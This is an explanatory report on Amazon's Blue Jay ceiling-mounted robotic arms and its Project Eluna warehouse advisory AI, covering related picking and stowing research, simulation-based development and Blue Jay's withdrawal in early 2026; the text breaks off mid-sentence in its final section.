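# Amazon's Blue Jay warehouse robot and Project Eluna AI system

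## What did Amazon announce in October 2025, and what had it automated already?

On October 22, 2025, Amazon announced two systems for its warehouses, Blue Jay and Project Eluna. Blue Jay was a group of robotic arms that worked together at one station, putting products into storage and taking them out. Project Eluna is an AI system that advises warehouse managers on where a backlog is likely and where to send workers. On February 25, 2026, Amazon added a note to its original announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, but that the underlying technology would continue to support employees. It added no such note about Eluna, which it had planned to pilot in Tennessee during the 2025 holiday season.

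### The path of an item

Amazon calls its large warehouses fulfillment centers. According to Amazon's guide to its public tours, goods arrive at the inbound dock, where workers unload them from trailers by forklift or stack them by hand onto pallets. The workers also separate vendors' direct shipments from stock transferred from other Amazon buildings.

The next step is stowing, or putting an incoming item into storage. Workers put each item wherever there is room, rather than grouping similar products, and computers track its location. The items go into pods, which are tall stacks of bins, and customers can buy an item once it is in a pod. Each pod has compartments about a foot square that hold up to ten items on average, according to Amazon's description of Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch introduced in May 2025.

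Picking begins when an order arrives and a mobile robot carries the right pod to a worker, who reads a screen, takes the item out of its bin and places it in a plastic box called a tote. Items in the same order may well come from different pods, so someone has to consolidate them, which means bringing together the items that will travel or be packed together. At the packing station, a computer recommends a box size and a machine measures out the tape. Other machines then apply the shipping label and weigh the package to check that its contents match the order.

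The next step is sortation, which sends packages or containers to the right lane, cart or truck for their destination. In a typical building, a sorter scans each label and pushes the package off the conveyor and down a slide to the correct trailer. Some trailers go to sorting centers for further transport, and others go to delivery stations, from which drivers deliver to customers.

People still do much of the handling. In *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, published in Supply Chain Dive, Stroh (2026) described a July visit to the building in Kent, Washington, which has about 3,500 workers and can handle more than a million items a day. Wheeled Hercules robots bring the pods to the workers, and projectors light up the part of the pod that holds the item, but a person still reaches in and takes it.

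Amazon intended its two new systems for different parts of this path. Blue Jay was to stow, pick and consolidate loose items before they were packed. Eluna handles no goods. Amazon started it on sortation, near the end of the path, where it was to help operations managers anticipate jams. An operations manager runs a shift or an area of the warehouse and decides where workers go; Amazon also uses the word "operator".

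### Thirteen years of robots

Until 2012, Amazon's workers walked the aisles and pulled products from tall shelves, sometimes guided by a printout, according to BloombergQuint. That year the company bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts maker of squat wheeled robots that bring the shelves to the worker. Amazon had to redesign its warehouses completely to use them. The Kent warehouse, which opened in 2016, was one of the first built around the robots.

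Robotic arms came later, including the three that Amazon compared with Blue Jay. Robin lifts packages off a conveyor and sets them on mobile robots, which carry them off for shipping. Cardinal takes one package of up to 50 pounds from a pile, reads the label and places it in the right cart. Sparrow moves single items from containers into totes before packing. Only Sparrow's work resembles Blue Jay's, because Robin and Cardinal handle finished packages, which have flat sides and labels. The descriptions of the three arms come from Amazon's guide to its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, a 2024 showcase with eight kinds of robotic system. Amazon estimated that such warehouses would be 25% more productive.

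By Amazon's count, Robin sorted one billion packages in 2022, an eighth of the orders Amazon delivered worldwide. The newer machines spread more slowly. In November 2024, ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots* reported that Robin was working in dozens of warehouses, while Amazon was still testing its other recent robots or had not rolled them out widely. For example, Amazon unveiled Proteus, a mobile robot that can move freely among people, in 2022. Four years later it was running at 25 US sites, according to Davey in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. Well before Blue Jay, therefore, an Amazon launch was already weak evidence that a machine would soon be common.

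The wheeled fleet, by contrast, grew very fast. Amazon had 350,000 robots in its warehouses in 2021, according to Thubron's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*. It delivered its millionth robot to a building in Japan in mid-2025.

Alongside its millionth robot, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating the movement of so many machines. The company compared it to a traffic management system for a congested city and said it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, but gave no baseline or method for that figure.

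A technical paper from Amazon Robotics, *DeepFleet* (2025), followed in August. It treats the warehouse floor as a network of points joined by permitted moves. Each robot has a position, a heading and a goal, and may be carrying a load. At each step it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The team trained models on the movements of real robots to predict what each robot would do next, then ran the predictions forward for 60 seconds and compared them with what had happened. The test data covered seven days on seven warehouse floors that were not used in training.

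The team tried four designs. The best of them overall looks at each robot and its near neighbors, and its predicted paths lay 8.68 meters from the true ones on average, even after the best possible alignment in time. It did better on congestion, which the team defined as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

(actual travel time − travel time with no other robots in the way) ÷ actual travel time

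The model's estimate of this share was off by 3.4%. A much larger model, which treated the whole floor as an image, was off by 187%, and it predicted robots jumping large distances from one second to the next.

These results concern forecasting, which saves travel time only when a planning system acts on the forecasts. The team listed adaptive routing among the uses it hoped to build on the models. The tests lend some support to the idea behind DeepFleet, but they do not measure the 10% cut in travel time, which remains Amazon's own figure. In mid-2025 Amazon presented that cut mostly as a future improvement. By October 2026 Infobae was reporting, as the company's account, that DeepFleet had already achieved it.

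### The fleet and the workforce in 2026

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company operates more than one million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*. This is a stronger claim than the usual count of robots "developed, produced and deployed", which FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* repeated in June, because a running total could include retired machines. Most of the robots are mobile units rather than arms, as Amazon had deployed more than 750,000 mobile robots before its total reached one million. But the balance is shifting toward arms, whose number an Amazon finance executive expected to more than double during 2026, Infobae reported. The company is also building new robot factories in Texas and Indiana.

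Amazon's human workforce has grown too. Amazon (2026) counted 1,595,000 full-time and part-time employees at the end of June 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. The count excludes contractors and temporary staff but includes office workers. In late 2025, about 350,000 of some 1.56 million employees held corporate jobs, according to Gulf News' *Amazon reports higher sales, earnings for 3Q on fast-growing web services*. A comparison of Amazon's million robots with its 1.6 million employees therefore includes many people who don't work in warehouses. Amazon also planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before, as Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reported.

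### The event in the Bay Area

Amazon shows its new logistics technology at a yearly event, Delivering the Future. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon melds AI with robotics and smart glasses to streamline deliveries* (2025) is a report from the October 2025 event, held in the San Francisco Bay Area. Amazon presented Blue Jay and Eluna as advances in "physical AI", a term Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia use for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. The term suits Blue Jay better than Eluna, which takes in data and produces recommendations.

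Amazon claimed that Blue Jay's coordinated arms could do in one workspace what had previously taken three robotic stations. It called these stations "assembly lines" on its event page and did not say which existing equipment it meant. The company was already testing Blue Jay at a facility in South Carolina, where the system could pick, stow and consolidate about 75% of the item types that Amazon stores. Each kind of product counts once in that percentage, however many units Amazon holds or sells, so the share of the daily flow of goods that Blue Jay could handle may be higher or lower, depending on how often customers order the remaining quarter.

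Amazon also said that Blue Jay had gone from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. It credited AI and digital twins, which are physically realistic computer simulations of a machine or building that let engineers test a design before they build it. Amazon planned for Blue Jay to eventually become a core technology at its Same-Day sites, which are smaller warehouses near cities that store, pack and send out orders for delivery the same day. Floor space there is presumably scarce, which would explain why Amazon emphasized fitting three stations into one.

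Amazon made softer claims for Eluna, which it described as agentic AI, meaning AI that works toward a goal in several steps with some autonomy, gathering data and proposing or taking actions. Eluna was to combine past and live data from across a building, predict bottlenecks and recommend responses. A manager could ask it in ordinary language where to move people. Amazon chose one fulfillment center in Tennessee for the first trial, and wanted Eluna to later help plan maintenance and rotate employees between tasks to reduce physical strain. It published no accuracy figure for Eluna and no results from earlier use, which is unsurprising for a system at the pilot stage. The announcement referred to a future pilot but the event page to a deployment already under way, so Eluna's exact stage was a little unclear.

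Amazon also showed smart glasses that would let delivery drivers scan packages, follow walking directions and record proof of delivery without taking out a phone. The glasses were still in development.

Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, spent much of his time talking about people. "There's always a person at the center," he told the audience, and in the written announcement he said the real headline was not about robots. SiliconANGLE suggested that he may have been responding to a recent report on leaked hiring plans. Nusca's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), which Fortune published that same morning, covered the same report.

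### What Amazon promised

Four promises run through Amazon's pages on the two systems:

- Faster delivery at low cost, chiefly through Blue Jay at Same-Day sites.
- Less reaching and lifting. Blue Jay was to keep employees working in their "power zone", between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, where strain is lowest.
- Fewer dashboards. Managers watch dozens of screens of live data, and Eluna was to spare them much of that and leave more time for coaching their teams.
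- Better jobs, as employees moved from stowing to quality control and problem-solving, with training in robotics and AI to help them.

Amazon set no target for any of these promises, so neither system can be measured against one. Without a target, a general gain in delivery speed can be mistaken for the promised result. Amazon (2026) reported its fastest third quarter ever for Prime members, its paying subscribers, with more than 1.5 billion items arriving the same day or overnight. Blue Jay's robot arms in South Carolina cannot have moved any of those items, because Amazon had given up the system by February, months before the quarter began. The faster delivery in the summer of 2026 must have come from something else, whether more warehouses close to customers, better placement of stock, other machines, or more people.

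## How did Blue Jay handle items?

Blue Jay's arms hung from an overhead track and gripped items with suction cups, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Blue Jay*. Robotics & Automation News also described the system as ceiling-mounted. Amazon's announcement mentions several arms without giving a number, but *Amazon Blue Jay Robot*, an article from a robotics trade association, says there were three. The overhead track presumably kept the floor below free for containers and conveyors, and an arm that slides along a track can be shorter than one bolted in place.

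Amazon's page now lists the station's three jobs as picking, stowing and consolidating, but the passage that IBTimes UK quoted in October 2025 had "sort" instead of "stow". Unlike a machine that sorts items and passes them along, one that stows them has to find room for them and record where it put them.

Amazon did not publish Blue Jay's items per hour, error rate or cost. It also did not say what kind of container the arms stored items in, or whether the arms could sense force. Blue Jay may have been too new for such figures, since TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* reports that Amazon later called it a prototype.

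The best guide to the rest is Amazon's published research on its other robots, mainly Robin, Sparrow and Vulcan. Any robot doing this work must find an item in a jumble, choose a grip, predict whether it will hold, lift the item, set it down and notice if something went wrong. Amazon's researchers have measured how well other robots perform most of these steps, though Blue Jay may have done better or worse.

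### Finding and identifying an item

A camera points down into a container of mixed goods, and software has to work out where one item ends and the next begins. The arm may lift two items at once if the software outlines them as one, or grip an item in a bad spot and drop or damage it if the software splits that item in two.

*ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a large collection of images from a Sparrow workcell, covering more than 190,000 different objects. Containers in the main set held an average of 10.5 visible objects. The team trained a standard vision model to outline the objects and scored it from 0 to 1. An outline counted as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least half of the total area the two covered. The model scored 0.72 overall, but 0.95 on containers with up to five objects and 0.38 on those with more than 26. It scored 0.25 on images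 from a different warehouse and 0.11 on containers packed with copies of one product.

Newer vision models should beat this 2023 baseline, but clutter still matters for a machine like Blue Jay. Its selling point was saving space, and the more densely a site packs its containers, the harder it is for a camera to tell the items apart.

The software also has to identify each product. The warehouse keeps a list of what each container should hold, so the task is to match the object to earlier photographs of the products on that list. In a test of 50,000 picks, the better of two baseline models chose the right product 77.2% of the time using images from before the pick, and 79.5% when it also had images of the object in the air. Some products differ only in a word on the label, such as the flavor of a coffee, so the workcell also had barcode scanners, and a person scanned any item the scanners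 missed.

### Choosing a grip

Suction is popular in warehouses because a suction tool needs only one good surface to grip, while a pinching gripper has to reach around the item. Suction works best on flat, rigid, fairly light things. Plastic bags, plush toys, round bottles and heavy boxes are harder to handle, and a suction cup can pull a box open or fold back the cover of a book.

Robin's tool has eight cups, and the software can switch each one on separately. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, defined a pick as a point on the package, an angle for the tool and a choice of cups. For each candidate, their software estimates

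F(scene, pick) = the probability that the pick will succeed

The model bases its estimate on features such as the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how squarely they meet the surface. The team trained the model on about 395,000 past picks. The robot checks the candidates in descending order of F and carries out the first one that its arm can reach without a collision. The ranking saves time because the robot cannot check every possible motion before acting.

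The team then compared ranking methods on working Robin robots, with about 1.16 million picks for each method. A rule that favored the least covered packages succeeded 92.3% of the time, and the learned ranking succeeded 93.7% of the time, which cut failures by nearly a fifth. In regular production, a version of the learned method reached 98% over more than 200 million packages. Because success rates differed so much between conditions, comparisons within one test are more informative than any single rate.

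Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) went on to improve the candidates themselves in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*. Their software shifts and turns the tool slightly to find the nearby pick with the highest F. They made a million picks with this adjustment and a million without it, in test cells that resembled Robin's. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Double picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%, perhaps because a better grip is also more likely to bring a neighboring package along. In about 4.5% of cases, with or without the adjustment, the robot found no pick it could carry out.

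Robin handles only finished packages, so a closer comparison with Blue Jay is a single Amazon arm that picked loose items from unsorted piles. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes this arm. The paper's main dataset had about 11 successful picks for every failure, or a 92% success rate if the sample reflects normal operation. In a smaller dataset, where the arm chose its picks at random and therefore often tried to pick partly covered items, the ratio was 4.4 to 1, or about 81%.

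The team trained a model on color images, depth images and maps of item categories to predict which picks would work. Given one successful and one failed pick, it rated the successful one higher 90.6% of the time, about four percentage points more often than an older model that relied on features chosen by experts. In a week of live use with about 17,000 attempts, the researchers estimated that the new model could cut failed picks by 38% and items dropped out of the robot's reach by 41%, but would cut double picks by only 2%. Rating 128 candidate picks took about 0.7 seconds on one graphics chip, a noticeable delay for a robot that has to move an item every few seconds.

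### Stowing by touch

Putting an item away can be harder than taking it out, because the robot may first have to make room. The bins in Amazon's pods are crowded and also have elastic bands across the front. A camera can show the items in a bin but not how far a bag of clothes will compress, and a suction cup can only hold an item.

Vulcan has force sensors for this reason. Amazon compared the robot's stowing tool to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. The ruler is a thin aluminum plank that pushes stored items aside. The straightener is a pair of paddles that hold the new item and feed it into the bin with small conveyor belts. Meanwhile, a separate machine pulls the elastic bands out of the way.

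According to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), the sensors let the robot control how hard the plank pushes, so it can stop before it crushes anything. The distance the plank travels shows how much room it has made. If the gap is narrower than the item, the robot keeps its grip and sends the item back to be tried elsewhere. The measurement also improves the estimate of the bin's free space for the next item. Estimates from cameras alone were 36 millimeters too low on average. Adding measurements from an earlier visit almost eliminated the average error, though single estimates still varied by about 34 millimeters.

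The team analyzed 100,000 stowing attempts in a working warehouse, and human observers checked every outcome:

| Outcome | Into free space | After pushing items aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Not stowed, but robot kept the item | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Most of the errors in the last row were items that fell to the floor, which happened in 3.8% of all attempts. Damage was much rarer, at 0.24%. The touch sensors also get little signal from thin and soft items. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin and slid to the floor after the robot had let go.

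In March 2025 these robots stowed an average of 224 items per hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. Given the drop rate, each robot would have dropped roughly ten items on the floor per hour. The comparison of speeds leaves out the work of one person who inspected the incoming items, removed those the robots could not take, such as liquids, and loaded the rest for three robots.

Whether Blue Jay needed a sense of touch depends on where it put items. Suction and cameras could be enough for open trays with spare room, but hardly for crowded pods with elastic bands. Even Vulcan uses a camera and a suction cup to pick items out.

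### Catching mistakes

A failed pick does little harm if the item stays in its container, because the arm can try again. If the item falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and if it is damaged, it needs replacing. A double pick is worse than it looks, because the second item ends up somewhere that doesn't match the warehouse's computer records. The scale at the packing station may detect an extra item in an order, but not one in the wrong storage bin.

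In the published tests, software is not yet very good at detecting double picks. The baseline model of Mitash and colleagues detected 34% of them from single images and raised a false alarm on 5% of normal picks. It also detected 73% of cases of opened or broken packaging. The researchers wrote that a warehouse typically needs to catch more than 95% of defects with fewer than 1% false alarms.

Because double picks are so rare, a 5% false alarm rate means that most alarms would be false. Suppose 9 in every 1,000 picks are double, close to the rate in the Robin test cells. The baseline model would catch three of the nine and stop the robot unnecessarily about 50 times. Several camera angles, a barcode scan or a weight check would improve on this, and Vulcan uses a camera to check on each pick that only the right item comes out. Amazon has not said which checks Blue Jay used.

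### Several arms in one space

Each robot described so far has an arm with a workspace largely to itself, but Blue Jay's arms shared one. *cuArms* (2026), a paper on planning software for such systems, describes how sharing a workspace lets arms do more work at once in less floor space. The software has to assign and order the arms' tasks while keeping the arms from hitting each other.

One way to avoid collisions is to give each robot its own area. *Multi-Robot Task Allocation for Homogeneous Tasks with Collision Avoidance via Spatial Clustering* (2025) does this by grouping nearby tasks and assigning each group to one robot. This keeps planning simple, but a robot whose area has little work may stand idle next to a busy one.

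The alternative is to let the arms cross into each other's space and plan their motions together. *cuArms* maps each arm's possible movements and then resolves the conflicts between them. It was applied to a job with eight welding arms and 40 tasks. *RoboBallet* (2025), funded by Google DeepMind and the robotics company Intrinsic, trained a neural network on randomly arranged robots, obstacles and tasks. The network then produced collision-free plans for a layout it had never seen, without further training.

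Neither project involved picking from a jumble of products. *Diffusion-Guided Multi-Arm Motion Planning* (2025) came closer. It simulated four arms around a bin, picking objects off the ground and dropping them in. In 89 of 100 trials, all four arms finished without hitting each other or the ground. The test ignored collisions with the bin and objects that the arms knocked over, so a real warehouse would be harder.

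The arms can delay each other even if they never collide. If every item took 12 seconds to stow, 8 to pick and 6 to consolidate, and each of three arms did one of these jobs, the station could finish at most one item every 12 seconds, or 300 per hour. The consolidating arm would be idle half the time. If all three arms could share all three jobs, the 26 seconds of work would spread evenly and the limit would rise to about 415 items per hour. But each arm would then need a tool that suits every job, and the arms would get in each other's way far more often.

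For Vulcan, Hudson and colleagues chose specialized machines that work in parallel. A wall of 32 slots holds items in reserve, and a small elevator fetches the next item in about eight seconds. Even a simple stow takes almost eleven seconds, so the main arm rarely has to wait. However, the reserve takes up floor space, which Blue Jay was supposed to save.

The same trade-off applies to breakdowns. Suppose three separate stations each work 95% of the time. When one stops, the other two can carry on while they have items in reserve. If the three jobs share one station, and a fault in any of them stops everything, all three run only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Even a dropped item could stop the station if a person has to step in among the arms to pick it up.

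A shared station could also be more robust than this if the remaining arms can take over from a broken one, but on a single track, a stuck arm could block its neighbors. Amazon did not disclose how Blue Jay handled faults or how much floor space it saved, so it is impossible to tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. It was most likely to be worthwhile at the Same-Day sites that Amazon had in mind.

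### What the 75% figure covers

Some reports changed the meaning of Amazon's claim that Blue Jay could handle "approximately 75%" of item types. Inside Retail wrote of 75% of items rather than item types, and Robotics & Automation News applied the figure only to item types at the South Carolina building.

Amazon had given the same 75% figure for Vulcan five months earlier. On its British site, it described this as about three quarters of the millions of products it offers, so for Vulcan at least, the percentage clearly counts products rather than sales. Amazon also claimed that Vulcan worked at a speed comparable to its employees', which the rates of 224 and 243 items per hour roughly support. It made no such claim for Blue Jay, and the 75% figure doesn't measure speed, since a robot that took a full minute per item could still handle 75% of item types.

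The figure is also hard to compare with older ones. Vision Systems Design's *Amazon Testing Robotic Arm that Identifies Individual Products* (2022) reported that Sparrow could handle 65% of more than 100 million products, but that total left out large goods such as appliances. Amazon also did not say how reliably Blue Jay had to handle a product for it to count toward the figure. Vulcan failed to stow about one item in seven, even after a person had removed the unsuitable ones.

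The share of item types the robot can handle may be far from the share of the work it can do. For example, if a warehouse stocks four products and the robot can handle three, it can handle 75% of the types. If the fourth product makes up 70% of units sold, the robot can handle only 30% of the units. If the fourth makes up 2%, the robot can handle 98%.

Orders with several items add a further complication. If each item had an independent 75% chance of being suitable, the robot could handle every item in a three-item order only 42% of the time:

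0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

For a five-item order it would be 24%, and for a single item, of course, 75%.

Real orders don't follow this formula, because customers don't choose their items independently. If someone buys three of the same product, either all three items are suitable or none are, so the chance goes back up to 75%. Someone stocking up on cleaning products may order several liquids at once, which may all be unsuitable. Even if exactly three quarters of the units sold were suitable, the true share for three-item orders could be anywhere between 25% and 75%, depending on how suitable and unsuitable items cluster. Amazon can also change this share by choosing which products to stock at a site with such a robot.

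If only some of an order's items are suitable for Blue Jay, the order can still go out on time, but a person has to fetch the remaining items and a person or machine has to bring the two parts together. This adds a round of consolidation, one of the three jobs that Blue Jay was supposed to combine at a single station.

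## How was Blue Jay built in about a year, and why was it withdrawn?

Blue Jay took about a year to go from concept to production, compared with three or more years for Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. These times are hard to compare because Amazon did not say when it started or stopped counting for any of the four robots. "Production" could mean a robot's first shift on real orders or its regular use in many buildings. Robin sorted a billion packages in 2022, while Blue Jay had only one known site. If Amazon counted Robin's years up to regular use and Blue Jay's up to its first trial, the real difference in development time was smaller than the difference between the reported times.

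Blue Jay's engineers could also build on earlier work. Amazon credited the robot's fast development to simulation and to data and experience from its existing robots, and its teams had already spent years on software that finds items and chooses grips. A company's latest robotic arm should take less time to develop than its first, even if its development tools haven't improved.

NVIDIA, which sells the simulation software, gave simulation more of the credit. Six days after Amazon's announcement, NVIDIA (2025) wrote that Blue Jay had reached production so quickly "thanks to simulation training". It named two of its products: Omniverse, software for building realistic 3D simulations, and Jetson, a family of small computers that sit on a robot and run its software. According to NVIDIA, Omniverse was shortening the development of Amazon's robotic arms and mobile robots "from years to months".

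Amazon described a narrower use of simulation, in which its engineers worked through dozens of prototypes with digital twins to test designs. NVIDIA's phrase suggests that Blue Jay's software also learned from simulated practice. Both accounts may be true, but neither company said which parts of the software were developed in simulation or how many of the prototypes were physical.

### Testing a robot before it exists

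Amazon did not publish its procedure for Blue Jay, but engineers who use digital twins generally follow the same steps. They first model the station, including each arm's length, weight and motor strength, the track, the containers, the cameras and a library of typical items. Even this model can reveal basic mistakes, such as a container just out of reach or a corner where two arms keep blocking each other.

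Next they add physics. The simulator advances in tiny steps of time. At each step, it works out which objects are touching, how hard they press on each other and where they will move. Suction needs a rule of its own, and the simplest one is

holding force = pressure difference × area of the cup

For example, a cup three centimeters wide with a pressure difference of half an atmosphere can hold about 35 newtons. Holding a one-kilogram item in place takes about 10 newtons. Lifting it with an upward acceleration equal to gravity takes about 20, so in the simulation the arm can move fast and stay well below the cup's limit.

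From one run to the next, the engineers then vary the lighting, the weight of the items and the friction between them, because they don't know the exact values. This technique is called domain randomization. Software that works across the whole range has a better chance of working in the warehouse, where the true values should fall within that range. But if the range is too wide, software that has to allow for extremely slippery bags may handle ordinary cardboard boxes far too slowly.

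In the simulation, the team can train software or test it. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the software tries an action, receives a score and adjusts itself. Agility Robotics trains its humanoid robot Digit this way on millions of scenarios in NVIDIA's simulator, partly so that it can recover its step when something disturbs it. To test software that is already written, engineers connect it to simulated cameras and motors instead of real ones. FieldAI, which makes software for robots in construction and in oil and gas, uses another NVIDIA simulator for this kind of testing.

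Simulation allows many more pick attempts than real hardware. A real station that attempts one pick every ten seconds makes 8,640 attempts in a day. A thousand simulated copies at the same speed would make 8.64 million, with no dropped items to collect.

The engineers use the results to change the design. They might lengthen an arm, move a camera or choose a different cup, and then rerun the same tests. Amazon probably saved the most time at this stage. A simulated change may take a day, whereas two dozen physical prototypes built one after another would take nearly two years if each took four weeks to order, assemble and test.

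Finally, the team builds the most promising version and tests the design again on real hardware. Where the results differ from the simulation, the engineers correct the simulation, for instance by lowering its estimate of friction, and repeat the steps.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Such differences are common, and roboticists call the problem the simulation-to-reality gap. In the suction example, suppose the item is a wrinkled plastic bag, and air leaking under the cup halves the pressure difference. The holding force drops from 35 newtons to about 18. The cup can still hold one kilogram while stationary, but it drops the item at the acceleration that was safe in the simulation. If the engineers halve the acceleration, the required force falls to 15 newtons, and the robot keeps the item but works more slowly than planned. A simulation that ignores leaks can therefore overestimate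 a station's speed.

Rigid boxes are fairly easy to simulate, but bags, clothes and soft toys are much harder because they fold and stretch under the cup. Small errors also build up in a pile of goods. If one item slides a centimeter farther than predicted, the next item comes to rest somewhere else, and after a few picks the real pile may look nothing like the simulated one.

Cameras add a second source of error, since a computer-generated image may lack the glare on shrink wrap or the dirt on a lens. Vision models can also lose accuracy when moved between real buildings. The model that Mitash and colleagues trained on Sparrow's images did far worse on pictures from a different warehouse. That comparison involved no simulation, so it does not measure the gap between simulation and reality.

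A simulator also contains exact values that a real robot must estimate, such as the free space in each bin. Vulcan's camera-based estimates of that space tended to be too low. Engineers therefore have to test the software with realistically inaccurate measurements instead of the simulator's exact values.

Amazon still treats the gap between simulation and reality as a research problem. Its job advertisement *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)* lists "sim2real transfer", the transfer of skills from simulation to real robots, among its robot AI team's research areas.

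Another approach is to train mainly on real-world data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* presents a robot model trained from scratch on half a million hours of it, or about 57 years. Real data avoids errors in simulated physics, but it is slow and expensive to collect. The company also acknowledges that GEN-1 does not solve all tasks.

Amazon has not published a comparison of Blue Jay's simulated and real performance. The difference may have been small, or it may have made the station much slower than planned.

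### The withdrawal

Business Insider reported in February 2026 that Amazon had shelved Blue Jay in January and moved many of its staff to other robotics projects. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) covered the report on February 18. Amazon spokesperson Terrence Clark confirmed the decision to journalists, and a week later Amazon added the note to its original announcement.

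Press accounts differ on how long the robot lasted. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Amazon Robotics shuts down Blue Jay sortation project*, wrote that the project lasted six months, while heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* puts it at four months, ending in late January. The end of January was only a little over three months after the announcement. Blue Jay worked for longer than that, because testing in South Carolina had begun before the announcement, but Amazon never gave a start date.

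Unnamed people who knew the project told Business Insider that Blue Jay was withdrawn because of its cost, the complexity of manufacturing it and difficulties with implementation, according to TechRepublic's summary. In *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, Jacobs linked the implementation difficulties to installation, which was complex mainly because the robot hung from the ceiling.

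The other reports are less clear on this point. Heise online wrote of problems during operation, and BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* said the robot fit poorly with the way the warehouse worked. The difference matters because a robot that is hard to install may still work well once it is in place. All these articles draw on the same Business Insider report, so they do not confirm one another. The heise article is also a translation from German, which may have made its wording less precise. Difficult installation is the more specific explanation and fits what is known of the design, but Blue Jay may also have had problems in operation.

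Clark neither accepted nor denied these reasons, but described the withdrawal as part of normal experimentation and said that "nearly all of the technologies are being carried over" to other work. The note on Amazon's page refers more vaguely to the technology "used to develop the program", which could equally mean the simulation tools, the arms or the picking software. Amazon has not named any machine now in use that contains parts of Blue Jay.

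### A prototype "tested in production"

After withdrawing Blue Jay, Amazon called it a prototype. TechRadar and BGR both pointed out that the company had not made this clear at launch. In October, Amazon had said the system was "already being tested in production" and would become a core technology for Same-Day sites, and had called it a "breakthrough technology" on its event page.

The two descriptions can both be accurate. A company can test a prototype on real orders in a working warehouse, and "tested" did indicate that the work was unfinished. But the claim about development time is weaker if Blue Jay was a prototype. Engineers also use "production" for the stage at which a factory can build a machine repeatedly at a predictable cost, and the reported manufacturing problems suggest that Blue Jay never reached that stage. Robin did, since Amazon was using it in dozens of warehouses by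 2024. A year is still fast for building a working prototype of a station with several arms, but it isn't comparable to three years for developing a machine that Amazon could install widely.

The short schedule may have contributed to the trouble. In a slower project, engineers use some of the time to replace expensive parts, simplify assembly and try out the installation in more than one building. If Amazon postponed that work to get Blue Jay running sooner, the costs would have become obvious only later. This is speculation, as none of the reported sources blamed the schedule.

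### From one large machine to smaller ones

Amazon was also changing the kind of warehouse Blue Jay was meant for. According to Jacobs, Blue Jay was designed for a type of same-day warehouse known inside Amazon as the Local Vending Machine. Business Insider's sources described these warehouses as single large structures with built-in automation, which left little room to rearrange equipment. Amazon was moving to a design called Orbital, which it could assemble from smaller units and fit into buildings of different shapes.

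A separate account had appeared in January, when Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon pins grocery ambitions on Orbital platform* quoted a LinkedIn post by Brittain Ladd, a supply chain consultant and former Amazon executive. Ladd wrote that Amazon had canceled the Local Vending Machine and was replacing it with Orbital. Ladd's information came from employees who had just learned they were losing their jobs. They may have had a grievance but were also in a position to know. Amazon did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

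Ladd also wrote that Amazon had spent $612 million over five years trying to build a very fast automated system for groceries and other goods. One source told Ladd, "We are burning a lot of capital and we aren't delivering." Amazon cannot have spent the whole sum on Blue Jay, which had existed for little more than a year. But the spending suggests that Amazon had reasons to rethink the whole warehouse, regardless of how it judged Blue Jay.

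Ladd called the Local Vending Machine Amazon's version of a micro-fulfillment center, a small automated warehouse often in or behind a store, but Business Insider's sources described it as massive. Both said Orbital replaced it. Amazon reportedly hopes to put Orbital units behind stores such as its Whole Foods supermarkets and use them to store chilled and frozen food. Jacobs reported that the first same-day site of this kind might not open until 2027.

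Amazon also planned a new robotic system for these warehouses, called Flex Cell, which would use parts of Blue Jay's technology but stand on the floor instead of hanging from the ceiling. An overhead track needs a structure that can carry the arms and absorb the jolts when they speed up or stop. If the building isn't strong enough, Amazon has to add steel. Workers also have to install and align everything overhead. A floor-mounted cell can arrive partly assembled and tested, and may be easier to replace if it breaks down.

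The same change could make simulation more useful. Engineers can reuse one digital twin with small changes if every site has the same cell, whereas a robot that is part of the building needs separate checks for each layout. The drawback is that the cell takes up floor space, which the overhead track presumably saved. Amazon has published nothing about Flex Cell's size, speed or cost, so it can't be compared with Blue Jay yet.

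### Whether the AI was at fault

Many reports treated the withdrawal as a failure of AI in the physical world. Tangermann commented in Futurism, "So much for building on AI breakthroughs." BGR counted Blue Jay among many AI robots that had fallen short of high expectations, and Fox News' *Amazon shelves Blue Jay warehouse robot* raised the question of what the episode meant for AI's future outside computers. Business Insider's milder conclusion, quoted in Briefly's *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot*, was that useful and affordable AI robots are hard to develop, partly because training data from the physical world is scarcer than text on the web.

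The reported reasons for the withdrawal mostly point elsewhere. A simple breakdown of the cost of a robotic station is

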